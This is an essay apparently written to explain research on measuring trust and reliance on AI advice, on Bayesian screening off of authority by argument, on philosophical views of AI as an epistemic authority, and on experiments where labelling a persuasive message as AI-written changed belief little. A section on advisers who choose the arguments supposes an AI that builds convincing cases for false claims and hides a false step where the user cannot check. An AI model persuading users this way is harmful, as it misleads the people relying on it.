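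An average weight can also hide how people use advice. A participant who ignores seven of ten recommendations and fully adopts the other three has an average weight of 0.3 without averaging the advice with their own estimate on any trial. Researchers often look for this by plotting all the weights and checking for peaks at 0 and 1. In the pixel task, though, 26% of the weights were below 0 or above 1. Love and colleagues attribute many of these to imprecise mouse movements when the advice was close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 50 and the advice is 51, a participant who accidentally selects 52 gets a weight of 2. Researchers commonly count weights below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and this rounding created almost all of the peaks in these data.

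### Two weights from the same answers

Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment shows how much the choice of average can matter. They asked 69 people, who took part as a university course assignment, to play a city manager and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. Participants revised their forecasts after seeing a number from an "enterprise AI" (described as the city's decision-support system), a "personal AI" (described as an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers chose all these numbers in advance, so no AI model took part.

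The weight of advice was calculated in two ways. The pooled weight was the single weight that best fitted all participants' answers combined. The other was calculated for each round, averaged over each participant's rounds, and then averaged across participants.

| Source of advice | Pooled weight | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
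| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first by one method and last by the other. The pooled method minimizes squared errors, so a round counts a hundred times as much when the advice is ten times as far from the first forecast. Suppose a participant ignores advice 10 units away and moves 70% of the way toward advice 100 units away. Her average weight is 0.35, but her pooled weight is 0.69.

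If everyone had used the same weight in every round, the two methods would have agreed. The pooled weights are higher, so weights must have tended to be larger where the gaps were larger. Perhaps participants doubted themselves when the advice was far from their own forecast, or perhaps the worst forecasters knew they were bad at forecasting and followed advice more. Each participant had only two rounds per source, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

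Neither column shows which source people trusted most. The margins of error in the first column overlap heavily, and the differences in the second are small enough to be due to chance. Each source also came with its own forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone.

When participants saw both AIs at once, the pooled weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast. The enterprise AI's weight was 0.65 when participants saw it alone. The tasks differed, but some drop would be expected because the measure is relative, and adding a second adviser splits the same total weight among more sources.

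The weight of advice also leaves out people who never ask for advice. In ten further rounds, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code before time ran out. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when they had ten seconds to type four characters, and in 20% when they had eight seconds to type ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. Some of them had tried and failed, so this measure reflects typing speed as well as willingness to consult the AI.

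### Working back from a change in credence

Most people who ask an AI whether something is true don't start with a numerical estimate like 40, but they can say how likely they think the claim is. A researcher can then run Bayes' rule backwards. Suppose the taxpayer's credence rises from 30% to 60% when the AI says "yes". Dividing the chance that the claim is true by the chance that it is false gives the odds, which have risen from 0.30/0.70 to 0.60/0.40. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which they rose:

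likelihood ratio = (0.60/0.40) / (0.30/0.70) = 3.5

If the AI errs equally in both directions and is right with probability *r*, the ratio is also r/(1 − r). Therefore

r = 3.5 / (1 + 3.5) = 0.78

She reacted as if she thought the AI had a 78% chance of being right. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if an unreliable adviser answers by tossing a coin, this corresponds to a trust of 0.56.

The calculation assumes that she changed her belief only because of the AI's word, not the reasons it gave. If the explanation alone would have doubled her odds, and the AI's word counts as separate evidence, the AI's word accounts for a ratio of only 1.75, which would mean she treats the AI as 64% accurate. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to show some participants the same explanation without its source, or a "yes" without an explanation.

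The assumption about errors also matters. An AI that says "yes" to 35% of true claims and 10% of false ones also has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If the taxpayer thought the AI was this cautious, she would be right to move to 60%, but it would be misleading to say she expected it to recognize 78% of true claims.

She must also report her credences accurately and update as Bayes' rule requires. People tend to round such numbers. If her "60%" could mean anything from 55% to 65%, the implied accuracy lies between 74% and 81%. Updating too little is a bigger problem. If she updates only half as far as she should in log odds, the likelihood ratio she assigns to the AI's answer is 3.5², or 12.25. She would then think the AI 92% accurate, although her update implies 78%. Comparing the accuracy she states with the accuracy her update implies would help show whether she trusts the AI too little or trusts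 it but updates too little.

### Response times

Psychologists also use the time people take to choose. The *drift diffusion model* treats a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence, which starts between two boundaries, one for each option, and drifts with random variation until it reaches one of them. From choices and response times, a researcher can estimate where the tally starts (the person's leaning before considering the case), how fast it drifts towards either option (how strongly the case favours that option) and how far apart the boundaries are (how cautious the person is). Response times can therefore help to distinguish two people who choose an AI equally often, one out of habit and the other because of the particular case.

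Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, fitted this model to the answers of 102 Colombian psychology and nursing students. The students read 30 scenarios in which somebody needs guidance, some factual and some social, and moved a slider between an AI (such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude) and a human. The average drift was −1.26 (towards the AI) for factual scenarios and 0.70 (towards the human) for social ones. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.50 is halfway between the boundaries. The students therefore seem to have had almost no general leaning towards either, and their choices depended on the kind of question.

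This shows whom the students would consult, which is useful and which a single trust score would miss. But the students received no answers from the AI or the human, so the model can't show how likely they thought either was to be right or how far an answer would have changed their minds. The AI was also always on the left of the screen, so a preference for one side could be mistaken for a preference for humans or AIs.

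Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also treat the correlation of 0.74 between the drift rates and the students' slider positions as evidence that drift is a valid measure of trust. But a positive correlation was almost guaranteed, because each student's choice and confidence came from the same slider, and the model used those choices to estimate the drift rates.

### Telling right advice from wrong

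All the measures so far describe how much people trust or rely on an AI. To judge whether they rely on it as much as they should, a researcher also needs to know when the AI was right.

Over-reliance and under-reliance seem easy to count, but there is a complication. Suppose a user gives a wrong answer, the AI gives the same wrong answer and she sticks with it. The traditional approach, which ten of the 22 studies took, counts this as over-reliance, even though the AI didn't change her answer. Ten other studies used an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It counts only cases in which either the user's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both:

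relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

If the AI gives right advice after 12 of a user's wrong answers and she switches to its answer 9 times, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If it gives wrong advice after 8 of her right answers and she keeps 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 0.5. The remaining two studies took a third approach and looked at whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse.

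These two ratios don't directly separate discrimination from a general readiness to accept advice. Someone who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, without telling right advice from wrong. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise, gives discrimination and readiness a separate number each. It assumes that each piece of advice seems sound to the user to some degree, that right advice seems sounder on average, and that she accepts whatever passes her cut-off. In the usual version, the perceived soundness of right advice and that of wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width.

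Take a user who accepts 85% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, with a share p of the curve below it. Then

discrimination = z(0.85) − z(0.60) = 1.036 − 0.253 ≈ 0.78

criterion = −[z(0.85) + z(0.60)] / 2 ≈ −0.64

A discrimination of 0 would mean that she couldn't tell right advice from wrong. A criterion of 0 would mean that she leaned towards neither accepting nor rejecting advice, and a negative criterion means that she leans towards accepting it. Her lean towards acceptance is strong. With the same discrimination and a criterion of 0, she would accept only 65% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice.

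A strong lean toward accepting an AI's answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose an AI contradicts a user on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. She accepts 68 of its right answers and rejects 8 of its wrong ones, which leaves her with 76 right answers. If she had accepted everything, she would have had 80. Even with her lean, she rejects more answers than her ability to tell right from wrong justifies. If the AI were right on only 50 of the 100 and she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, she would get about 63 right, and dropping the lean would raise that to 65.

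*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. It then divides the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from failing to tell which recommendations to follow.

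The user above followed 80 recommendations out of 100 and got 76 answers right. Suppose an ideal decision-maker with the same information would get 88 right, or 86 if required to follow exactly 80 recommendations. The user then lost 2 answers because of how often she followed the AI and 10 because of which recommendations she followed, so telling her to trust the AI more or less would do little good. The method can also use payoffs instead of right answers, so that an unexpected tax penalty counts for more than an unnecessary phone call. The researcher has to know what a person could have worked out from the information available to her, which is much easier in a laboratory than in an ordinary conversation with an AI.

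### Do ratings predict what people do?

Published correlations between trust ratings and reliance range from modest to very strong, partly because researchers calculate them differently.

Srinivasan and Thomason found some of the strongest links between stated trust and reliance on an AI. They gave science questions to 60 people with degrees and diagnosis problems to 20 doctors, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 64% or 71% of the time. The trust that participants stated after one problem had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often they switched to the AI's answer on the next. The doctors' mistakes also varied with their stated trust. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

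However, Srinivasan and Thomason had first grouped all participants' answers by trust level, from 0 to 10, and calculated the share of switches at each level. This averages away most of the differences between individual decisions. If the chance of switching rose steadily from 30% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10, and all levels were equally common, the correlation across trust levels would be almost 1 with enough data, but the correlation across individual decisions would be only about 0.25. The strong correlations show that people with higher stated trust switch more on average, but not that a researcher could predict what a particular person will do.

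In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.43 with their tendency to follow the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. But within each of the three versions of the AI's explanations, the correlation was negative, clearly so in two of them. The overall correlation was positive only because versions with higher average trust also had higher average agreement with the AI, so it is weak evidence about whether a more trusting person follows the AI more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". If the same answers can count as trust or as reliance, a correlation between the two is hard to interpret without knowing how each was measured.

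Ratings may also reflect things that behaviour doesn't. Jones and colleagues found that ratings mostly tracked reliance, but participants in one experiment rated an unhelpful AI assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In experiments where participants never learned the right answers, their ratings varied somewhat with the quality of the advice even though their reliance didn't.

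## Should trust in the speaker still count once the argument is known?

Suppose the taxpayer has read the AI's explanation, looked up the rule it relies on and understood both. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a speaker's reliability should matter very little by that point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, imagines a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie then make equally surprising claims about physics. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith. Each says his argument is the best he can give. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely and Ernie's 10%.

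So far, credentials and arguments seem to work in the same way. But suppose Arthur now asks for whatever he hasn't heard, and learns that Barry and Charles have equally good arguments and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Barry's advantage over Charles, which came from his credentials, should almost disappear, while David's advantage over Ernie, which came from his argument, should remain. Arthur still has reason to ask for the argument when he knows the speaker's credentials, but he has little reason to ask about credentials once he fully knows the argument.

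### Screening off

Yudkowsky explains this difference with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it. Experts come across these arguments and believe the claim because of them. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for the claim only because it suggests that a good argument exists. Someone who already has the argument in front of her doesn't need that hint, so

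P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is its probability given the argument alone. When the two are equal, the argument *screens off* the expert's belief.

Yudkowsky's example is a garden sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time. The pavement becomes slippery one minute after the sprinkler starts and stays slippery until just after it stops, so when the sprinkler is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If he can see the sprinkler running, he should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change this, because the night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

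The taxpayer's case works in the same way if we make up some figures. Suppose there is a good argument for 80% of true claims about tax and for 10% of false ones. (A good argument can have a false conclusion if, for example, there is an exception that nobody has noticed.) Her accountant endorses 95% of the claims that have a good argument and 5% of those that don't. Starting from 30%, her credence should be:

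| What she knows | Credence |
|---|---|
| The accountant says yes | 70% |
| There is a good argument | 77% |
| There is a good argument, and the accountant says yes | 77% |
| There is no good argument, but the accountant says yes | 9% |

The accountant's "yes" is strong evidence by itself. Once she knows whether there is a good argument, it makes no difference.

### What the listener has to know

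This result depends on the listener's ability to tell a good argument from a bad one. Yudkowsky grants that a technical argument is just "impressive noises" to someone who can't follow it. Suppose the taxpayer finds an explanation convincing 90% of the time when there is a good argument and 60% of the time when there isn't. A convincing explanation should then raise her credence from 30% to only 36%. If the accountant also says yes, it should rise to 72%, assuming her mistakes are unrelated to the accountant's. The argument doesn't screen off the accountant's opinion, because the taxpayer has only a rough idea of whether the argument is good.

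The listener must also have heard everything that convinced the expert. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that this rarely happens. He said that only a few areas have full technical cases presented to people who can understand them, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what persuaded them. The accountant might cite one rule but be confident because she has filed forty such amendments without trouble. Her confidence is then evidence of that experience, which her explanation leaves out.

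An AI's explanation may be incomplete in a similar way. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that people can usually reconstruct some of a human expert's reasoning because they share the expert's standards, but that they can't do this with many AI systems. If the explanation isn't what produced the AI's answer, the AI's record on similar questions is still separate evidence after the taxpayer has understood the explanation.

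Finally, trust in the speaker can still count when nobody has left out evidence against the claim. In the figures above, the accountant knew no more about exceptions than the taxpayer did. Suppose instead that she would notice nine out of ten exceptions and say no. After hearing a good argument, the taxpayer is 77% confident in the claim, and the remaining 23% is the chance that some exception makes it false. If the accountant now endorses the argument, the taxpayer's confidence should rise to 97%. If a student who would notice only one exception in ten endorses the same argument, it should rise only to 79%.

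Yudkowsky concedes that trust in the speaker still counts a little once the argument is known. Good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and hearing the evidence they considered doesn't show whether they missed any. He adds that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He thinks readers should give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But he thinks this advantage is small and that a stronger argument easily outweighs it, and he reports finding a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

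Once the argument is known, how much trust in the speaker should still count depends on the subject. In algebra, a reader can check every line, and no exception outside the proof can make it wrong. Tax law has many exceptions, and the taxpayer may not know where to look for them. Yudkowsky wrote that his advice doesn't apply to global warming, because there are so many observations to consider that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

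A 2024 commenter on the post added that people often think they understand an argument well enough when they don't. Popular cranks explain things well and point out apparent flaws in the experts' case. A listener who checks only part of an argument may miss the one step that is wrong.

Partial checks can still be useful. Suppose an argument has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, which gives a 60% chance that they all are. If the taxpayer checks eight steps and finds them right, this chance rises to 90%. But that assumes the steps she can't check are no worse than the others. An adviser who wanted to mislead her would put the false step where she couldn't check it, and her eight successful checks would be very little evidence that the whole argument is right. So what she should conclude from a partial check depends on how honest she thinks the adviser is.

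### Is it a fallacy to consider the source?

Textbooks on reasoning often list appeals to authority and attacks on a speaker's character as fallacies. The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner argue that information about a source is normally relevant evidence, so using it is not a fallacy. The calculations above support their view. The accountant would probably have noticed an exception and the student would not, so the taxpayer would be wrong to stay at 79% just because both gave the same argument. But her dislike of an author is no reason to reject a proof she has checked.

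*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) makes a similar case about writing by AI. Publication in a demanding journal is imperfect evidence that an article's reasoning is good. The post argues that a reader likewise has better reason to take an email or article seriously if a respected colleague worked to find the right words than if the colleague merely approved text generated by an LLM.

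This is a sensible way to choose what to read, and it is compatible with screening off, because the reader hasn't yet assessed the argument. It is a weaker reason to reject an argument she has read and checked. The comparison also depends on how good the LLM is. If a reader finds that a particular model reasons better about some subject than her colleagues do, she should take its unedited drafts on that subject more seriously than theirs.

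### When the speaker chooses the arguments

An adviser who knows the arguments on both sides can present only the ones that suit it. The taxpayer then has to consider how often she would have heard an equally convincing case if the claim were false.

Suppose an AI can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Of 1,000 taxpayers who ask it to argue that they can amend their returns without a penalty, 300 can and 700 can't. It convinces 285 of the 300 and 140 of the 700. Of the 425 it convinces, 285 are right, so a convincing case should raise a taxpayer's credence that she can amend without a penalty from 30% to 67%.

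Now suppose the AI argues so well that it can produce a convincing case for 90% of false claims, or 630 of the 700. Her credence should then rise only to 285/915, or 31%. The text she reads may be identical in both situations, but in this one she would be more likely to read something like it if the claim were false.

These figures apply to an AI that argues for whatever it has been asked to support. The result is very different for an honest AI. Suppose the second AI, which could make a convincing case for almost anything, argues only for answers it has judged to be right, and judges correctly 90% of the time. She will then hear a convincing "yes" in 85.5% of cases where the claim is true (0.9 × 0.95) and in 9% of cases where it is false (0.1 × 0.9). Her credence should rise to 80%, compared with 79% if the same AI had said "yes" without an explanation.

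So if a listener can tell only that a very persuasive adviser's arguments sound convincing, they give her almost no evidence beyond the adviser's word. Nearly all her evidence comes from her trust in the adviser. This is almost the reverse of screening off, in which Yudkowsky's listener understands the argument and has little use for the speaker's credentials.

The taxpayer can test her judgment by asking the AI, in a new conversation, to argue that she can't amend without a penalty. If she finds that case just as convincing, her sense of being convinced is a poor guide on this subject. She could then look for evidence that the AI can't shape, such as the wording of the rule on the tax office's website.

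### Learning to ignore good arguments

Some people go further and stop listening to arguments altogether. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended them in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 post on his LiveJournal blog. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't hire people with "the basic skill of believing arguments", which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they didn't like it. Alexander at first agreed, but later decided that it would be a terrible idea for people to accept conclusions this way.

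In a slightly edited repost of the essay (2019), he recalls that when he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The rebuttals of the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say.

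Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence either way, so he should keep the credence he started with. This is right. In the example above, the taxpayer's credence would stay at 30% if the AI could make a convincing case for 95% of false claims as well as 95% of true ones.

But Alexander also says that he will then refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. The calculation doesn't support that, because someone who thought a claim 30% likely before hearing a worthless argument for it should still think it 30% likely afterwards. His rule also depends on false arguments being as convincing as true ones, which varies with the subject and the listener. He says that he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and ignores arguments only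 in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

He thinks people with less education should be much more cautious than that, because a politician or a dishonest salesman could argue them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird. This keeps out bad ideas only if their existing beliefs are good, and he points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. He also accepts that people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

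Yudkowsky and Alexander give nearly opposite advice, but to different listeners. Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur can understand the technical arguments, while Alexander describes someone who knows that he can't. Both could be right, so the listener has to decide whether she can understand the arguments. Alexander realized that he couldn't when he noticed that incompatible theories had all convinced him. Many people never compare theories this way, and someone who has read only Velikovsky may feel that she understands ancient history when she doesn't.

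People who ignore arguments still have to judge sources. Alexander had to choose the professors over the cranks. He could rely on the professors' jobs and reputations, but an AI has no professorship, so the taxpayer would have to judge it by its record or by what others have found out about it.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have a related dispute about *epistemic authorities*, advisers who are much better placed than the listener to know the truth about a subject. Suppose a patient has reasons to think she has one illness, and her doctor says she has another. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor's opinion should replace her reasons or be weighed alongside them.

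According to *preemptionism*, an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons. Linda Zagzebski, the best-known defender of this view, took the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The main argument for it, as Lange explains, is based on track records. If an authority is reliably better than you at getting the right answer, you will do best by adopting its answer every time, because mixing in your own reasons can only lower your accuracy.

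A listener can lose accuracy by overriding a more reliable adviser, even if she does so only some of the time. Suppose an adviser gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the listener gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the adviser will be right on 36 of these. If the listener adopts all of the adviser's answers, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a random third of the disagreements, she gets 80 right.

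She should still use her own view when deciding how confident to be. When the two of them agree, the adviser is right on 54 of 58 questions, or 93%. When they disagree, it is right on 36 of 42, or 86%. A listener who ignored her own view would put the chance at 90% in both cases, and would be slightly wrong each time. She should accept the adviser's answer in every case, but be less sure of it when her own answer differs. That could matter if she is deciding whether to get a second opinion before an operation.

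Her own reasons should sometimes change the answer too, if she can tell when they are good. Suppose that in five of the disagreements she knows a relevant fact the adviser doesn't, and she is right in four of those. If she overruled the adviser only in those five, she would get 93 right instead of 90.

Jennifer Lackey and others hold a *total evidence* view, in which the listener gives the authority's opinion a lot of weight but combines it with her own reasons. Lackey objects that preemptionism can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. A cult member who lets the leader's word replace her own reasons loses much of what could have shown her that the leader was unreliable. Unlikely claims should lower her trust in the leader, but they can't if she has set aside her own view of what is likely.

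Preemptionists can reply that they set aside only reasons about the claim, and that evidence about the authority's reliability still counts. But the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. If a cult leader says the world will end on Tuesday, a member's reasons for doubting the prediction are also her best reasons for doubting the leader. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of preemptionism, in which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

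### Can an AI be an authority?

Lange applies this dispute to AI and argues that preemption is riskier there than with human experts. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. The system also doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. This second point applies less well to an LLM, which can express doubt and give reasons, than to a diagnostic system that returns only a verdict. But users often can't tell whether an LLM's doubts and reasons reflect how it reached its answer.

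Lange proposes that people should defer by default to an AI that has proved itself superior in a field, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four kinds of case. For the taxpayer, these might arise when she asks about foreign tax law but the AI has only proved itself on domestic law, when there are signs that it keeps getting deadlines wrong, when an equally reliable accountant disagrees with it, or when she has a letter from the tax office that it hasn't seen.

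This is closer to Hexsel's limited preemption than to weighing evidence, although Lange presents it as a total evidence view. Someone who weighs evidence doesn't need a list of exceptions, because she adjusts her credence by the right amount for each new fact. If the AI says yes, an equally reliable accountant says no, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two answers cancel out and she returns to her initial credence of 30%. A list is easier to use, though, and most people reading a letter from the tax office don't calculate likelihood ratios.

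Lange also thinks that few current AI systems would easily qualify for such deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come close. He adds that doctors who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the AI is wrong. This is a reason for doctors to keep judging cases themselves even when this doesn't improve the current diagnosis.

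Other philosophers doubt that an AI can be an authority at all. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. They argue that an LLM has no beliefs and so can't know anything. Rico Hauswald, in a 2025 article discussed in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), considers three responses: denying that LLMs are authorities, accepting that they have states such as beliefs, or changing the standard view. He chooses the third. For Hauswald, deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to adopt them, which is appropriate if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth.

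Mizrahi gives two arguments against this. One is that if LLMs are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of producing speech without regard for whether it is true, their outputs shouldn't be treated as signs of the truth. The other is that LLMs can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they say.

Hauswald's reply, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, early 2026), raises a fair question in its title. A thermometer has no regard for the truth either, but people are right to believe it if it works. A taxpayer can check whether an LLM's answers about tax are accurate without first deciding whether it has beliefs or cares about being right. An adviser's lack of concern for the truth would be a reason to distrust her if we knew nothing else about her, but a long record of correct answers could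 outweigh it.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reject the claim that an AI's high accuracy gives people a duty to rely on its predictions. They argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. A summary from their institute, IBME's *New Publication*, adds that AI can have only a weak form of authority, in certain contexts. Their account of expertise comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the knower. An accurate AI could lack all of those qualities, and its answers could still deserve high credence. So their conclusion is more about what the AI is than about how confident the taxpayer should be in its answers.

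The taxpayer has more reason to consider the argument about responsibility. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's assertions can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. As a general rule this seems too strong. If an AI that nobody answers for had been right on 10,000 tax questions out of 10,000, it would be odd to give no credence to its next answer. But responsibility can affect accuracy. If the firm behind the AI promised to pay any penalty resulting from a wrong answer, the firm would have a reason to test the AI and to stop it from answering questions it gets wrong. The promise would therefore be some evidence that the answer was right. It would also give the taxpayer a reason to act on the answer even if her credence stayed the same, because a mistake would cost her less.

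## Does it matter to belief whether people are told an AI wrote the message?

A taxpayer has most reason to care who wrote an explanation of tax law when she can't judge the explanation herself. To test whether people do care, experimenters show them the same message and change only the source label. In several of these experiments, saying that an AI wrote the message changed belief little or not at all, although it often lowered people's opinion of the author. The clearest exceptions are a set of conversations about COVID-19, in which people shifted their views more when they thought they were talking to a human, and an experiment in which labeling bad arguments as human-written made them seem better.

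### One message, several labels

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,500 taxpayers into three equal groups and gives them all the AI's explanation. She tells one group that an AI wrote it, tells another that an accountant wrote it, and tells the third nothing about the author. Since everyone reads the same words, only the label or chance can explain a difference in how strongly the groups believe the explanation afterwards.

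Suppose readers think a claim is 30% likely to be true, and trust accountants at 0.8 but AIs at 0.4. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a message that just says "yes" should leave readers who are told an accountant wrote it 29 points more confident than readers who are told an AI did. An explanation that they can check should narrow this gap.

If the researcher finds no gap, readers may have judged the explanation on its merits, or they may simply trust AIs as much as accountants. The unlabelled group helps to tell these apart, because readers who go by the source should be less impressed by an anonymous explanation than by an expert's. (They may still imagine an author for the anonymous one, and some will guess that it was an AI.)

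### Messages that worked under any label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ran an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. They then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

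The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points more than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were. People noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed them.

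Equal trust in human and AI experts can't easily explain this, because the message was just as persuasive when it wasn't attributed to either. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers seem to have judged the message by its content. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical writing is credible whoever it comes from. They had also asked GPT-4o to use expert endorsements, so readers could trust the experts in the message whatever they thought of its author.

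The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. Within the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the average shift by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, which is nearly a third of that shift. When the researchers left out people who didn't believe their label, the estimated reduction rose from 1.0 to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older participants, the estimated reduction was 3.1 points. Support for a policy also differs from belief in a claim, since someone can accept every fact in a message about student athletes and still oppose paying them.

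Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, measured belief more directly. They analysed data from 955 people who had described a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief they held that most experts reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a two-round conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two labels.

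It is less clear that people in the second group thought they were talking to a person, because the researchers never said the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of this group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model without the label. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. But their larger model added six terms at once, covering the label, whether GPT-4o wrote in a more human style, and how these might combine with each other and with the type of belief. The Bayes factor applies to all six terms together, so it overstates the evidence against an effect of the label alone. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-generated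 corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they were labelled as coming from a human expert.

### A human label that changed more minds

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method and got a different answer. The 554 participants in their final sample lived in the US or UK and had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines. Each described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory over three rounds or, in a control group, chatted about the fire department.

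In Ballot and colleagues' study, people who knew they were talking to an AI lowered their confidence in the theory by about 7 points out of 100, while people who thought they were talking to a human lowered theirs by about 13. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might see an AI as neutral and feel less need to save face in front of it. Participants in the human group were told they would be talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of them a medical expert, and it made no difference which.

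The human label nearly doubled the effect of the conversation, but the extra evidence this implies is small. If someone starts out 80% sure of a theory, a conversation that brings him down to 73% divides his odds by 1.48, and one that brings him down to 67% divides them by 1.97. Changing the label therefore accounts for a factor of 1.33, which is how much a bare "no" from an adviser who is right 57% of the time should change the odds.

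Even this may be too high. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those assigned to the human label, but had no such reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and such people remained in the AI group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the average drop in the human-label group from 13 points to about 9. If they had moved as far as the AI group did, the average would have been about 11. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may still have differed in how suspicious or persuadable they were.

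The human label also came with a backstory and artificial delays, so the label wasn't the only difference between the groups. Claude wrote in the same human-like style for both.

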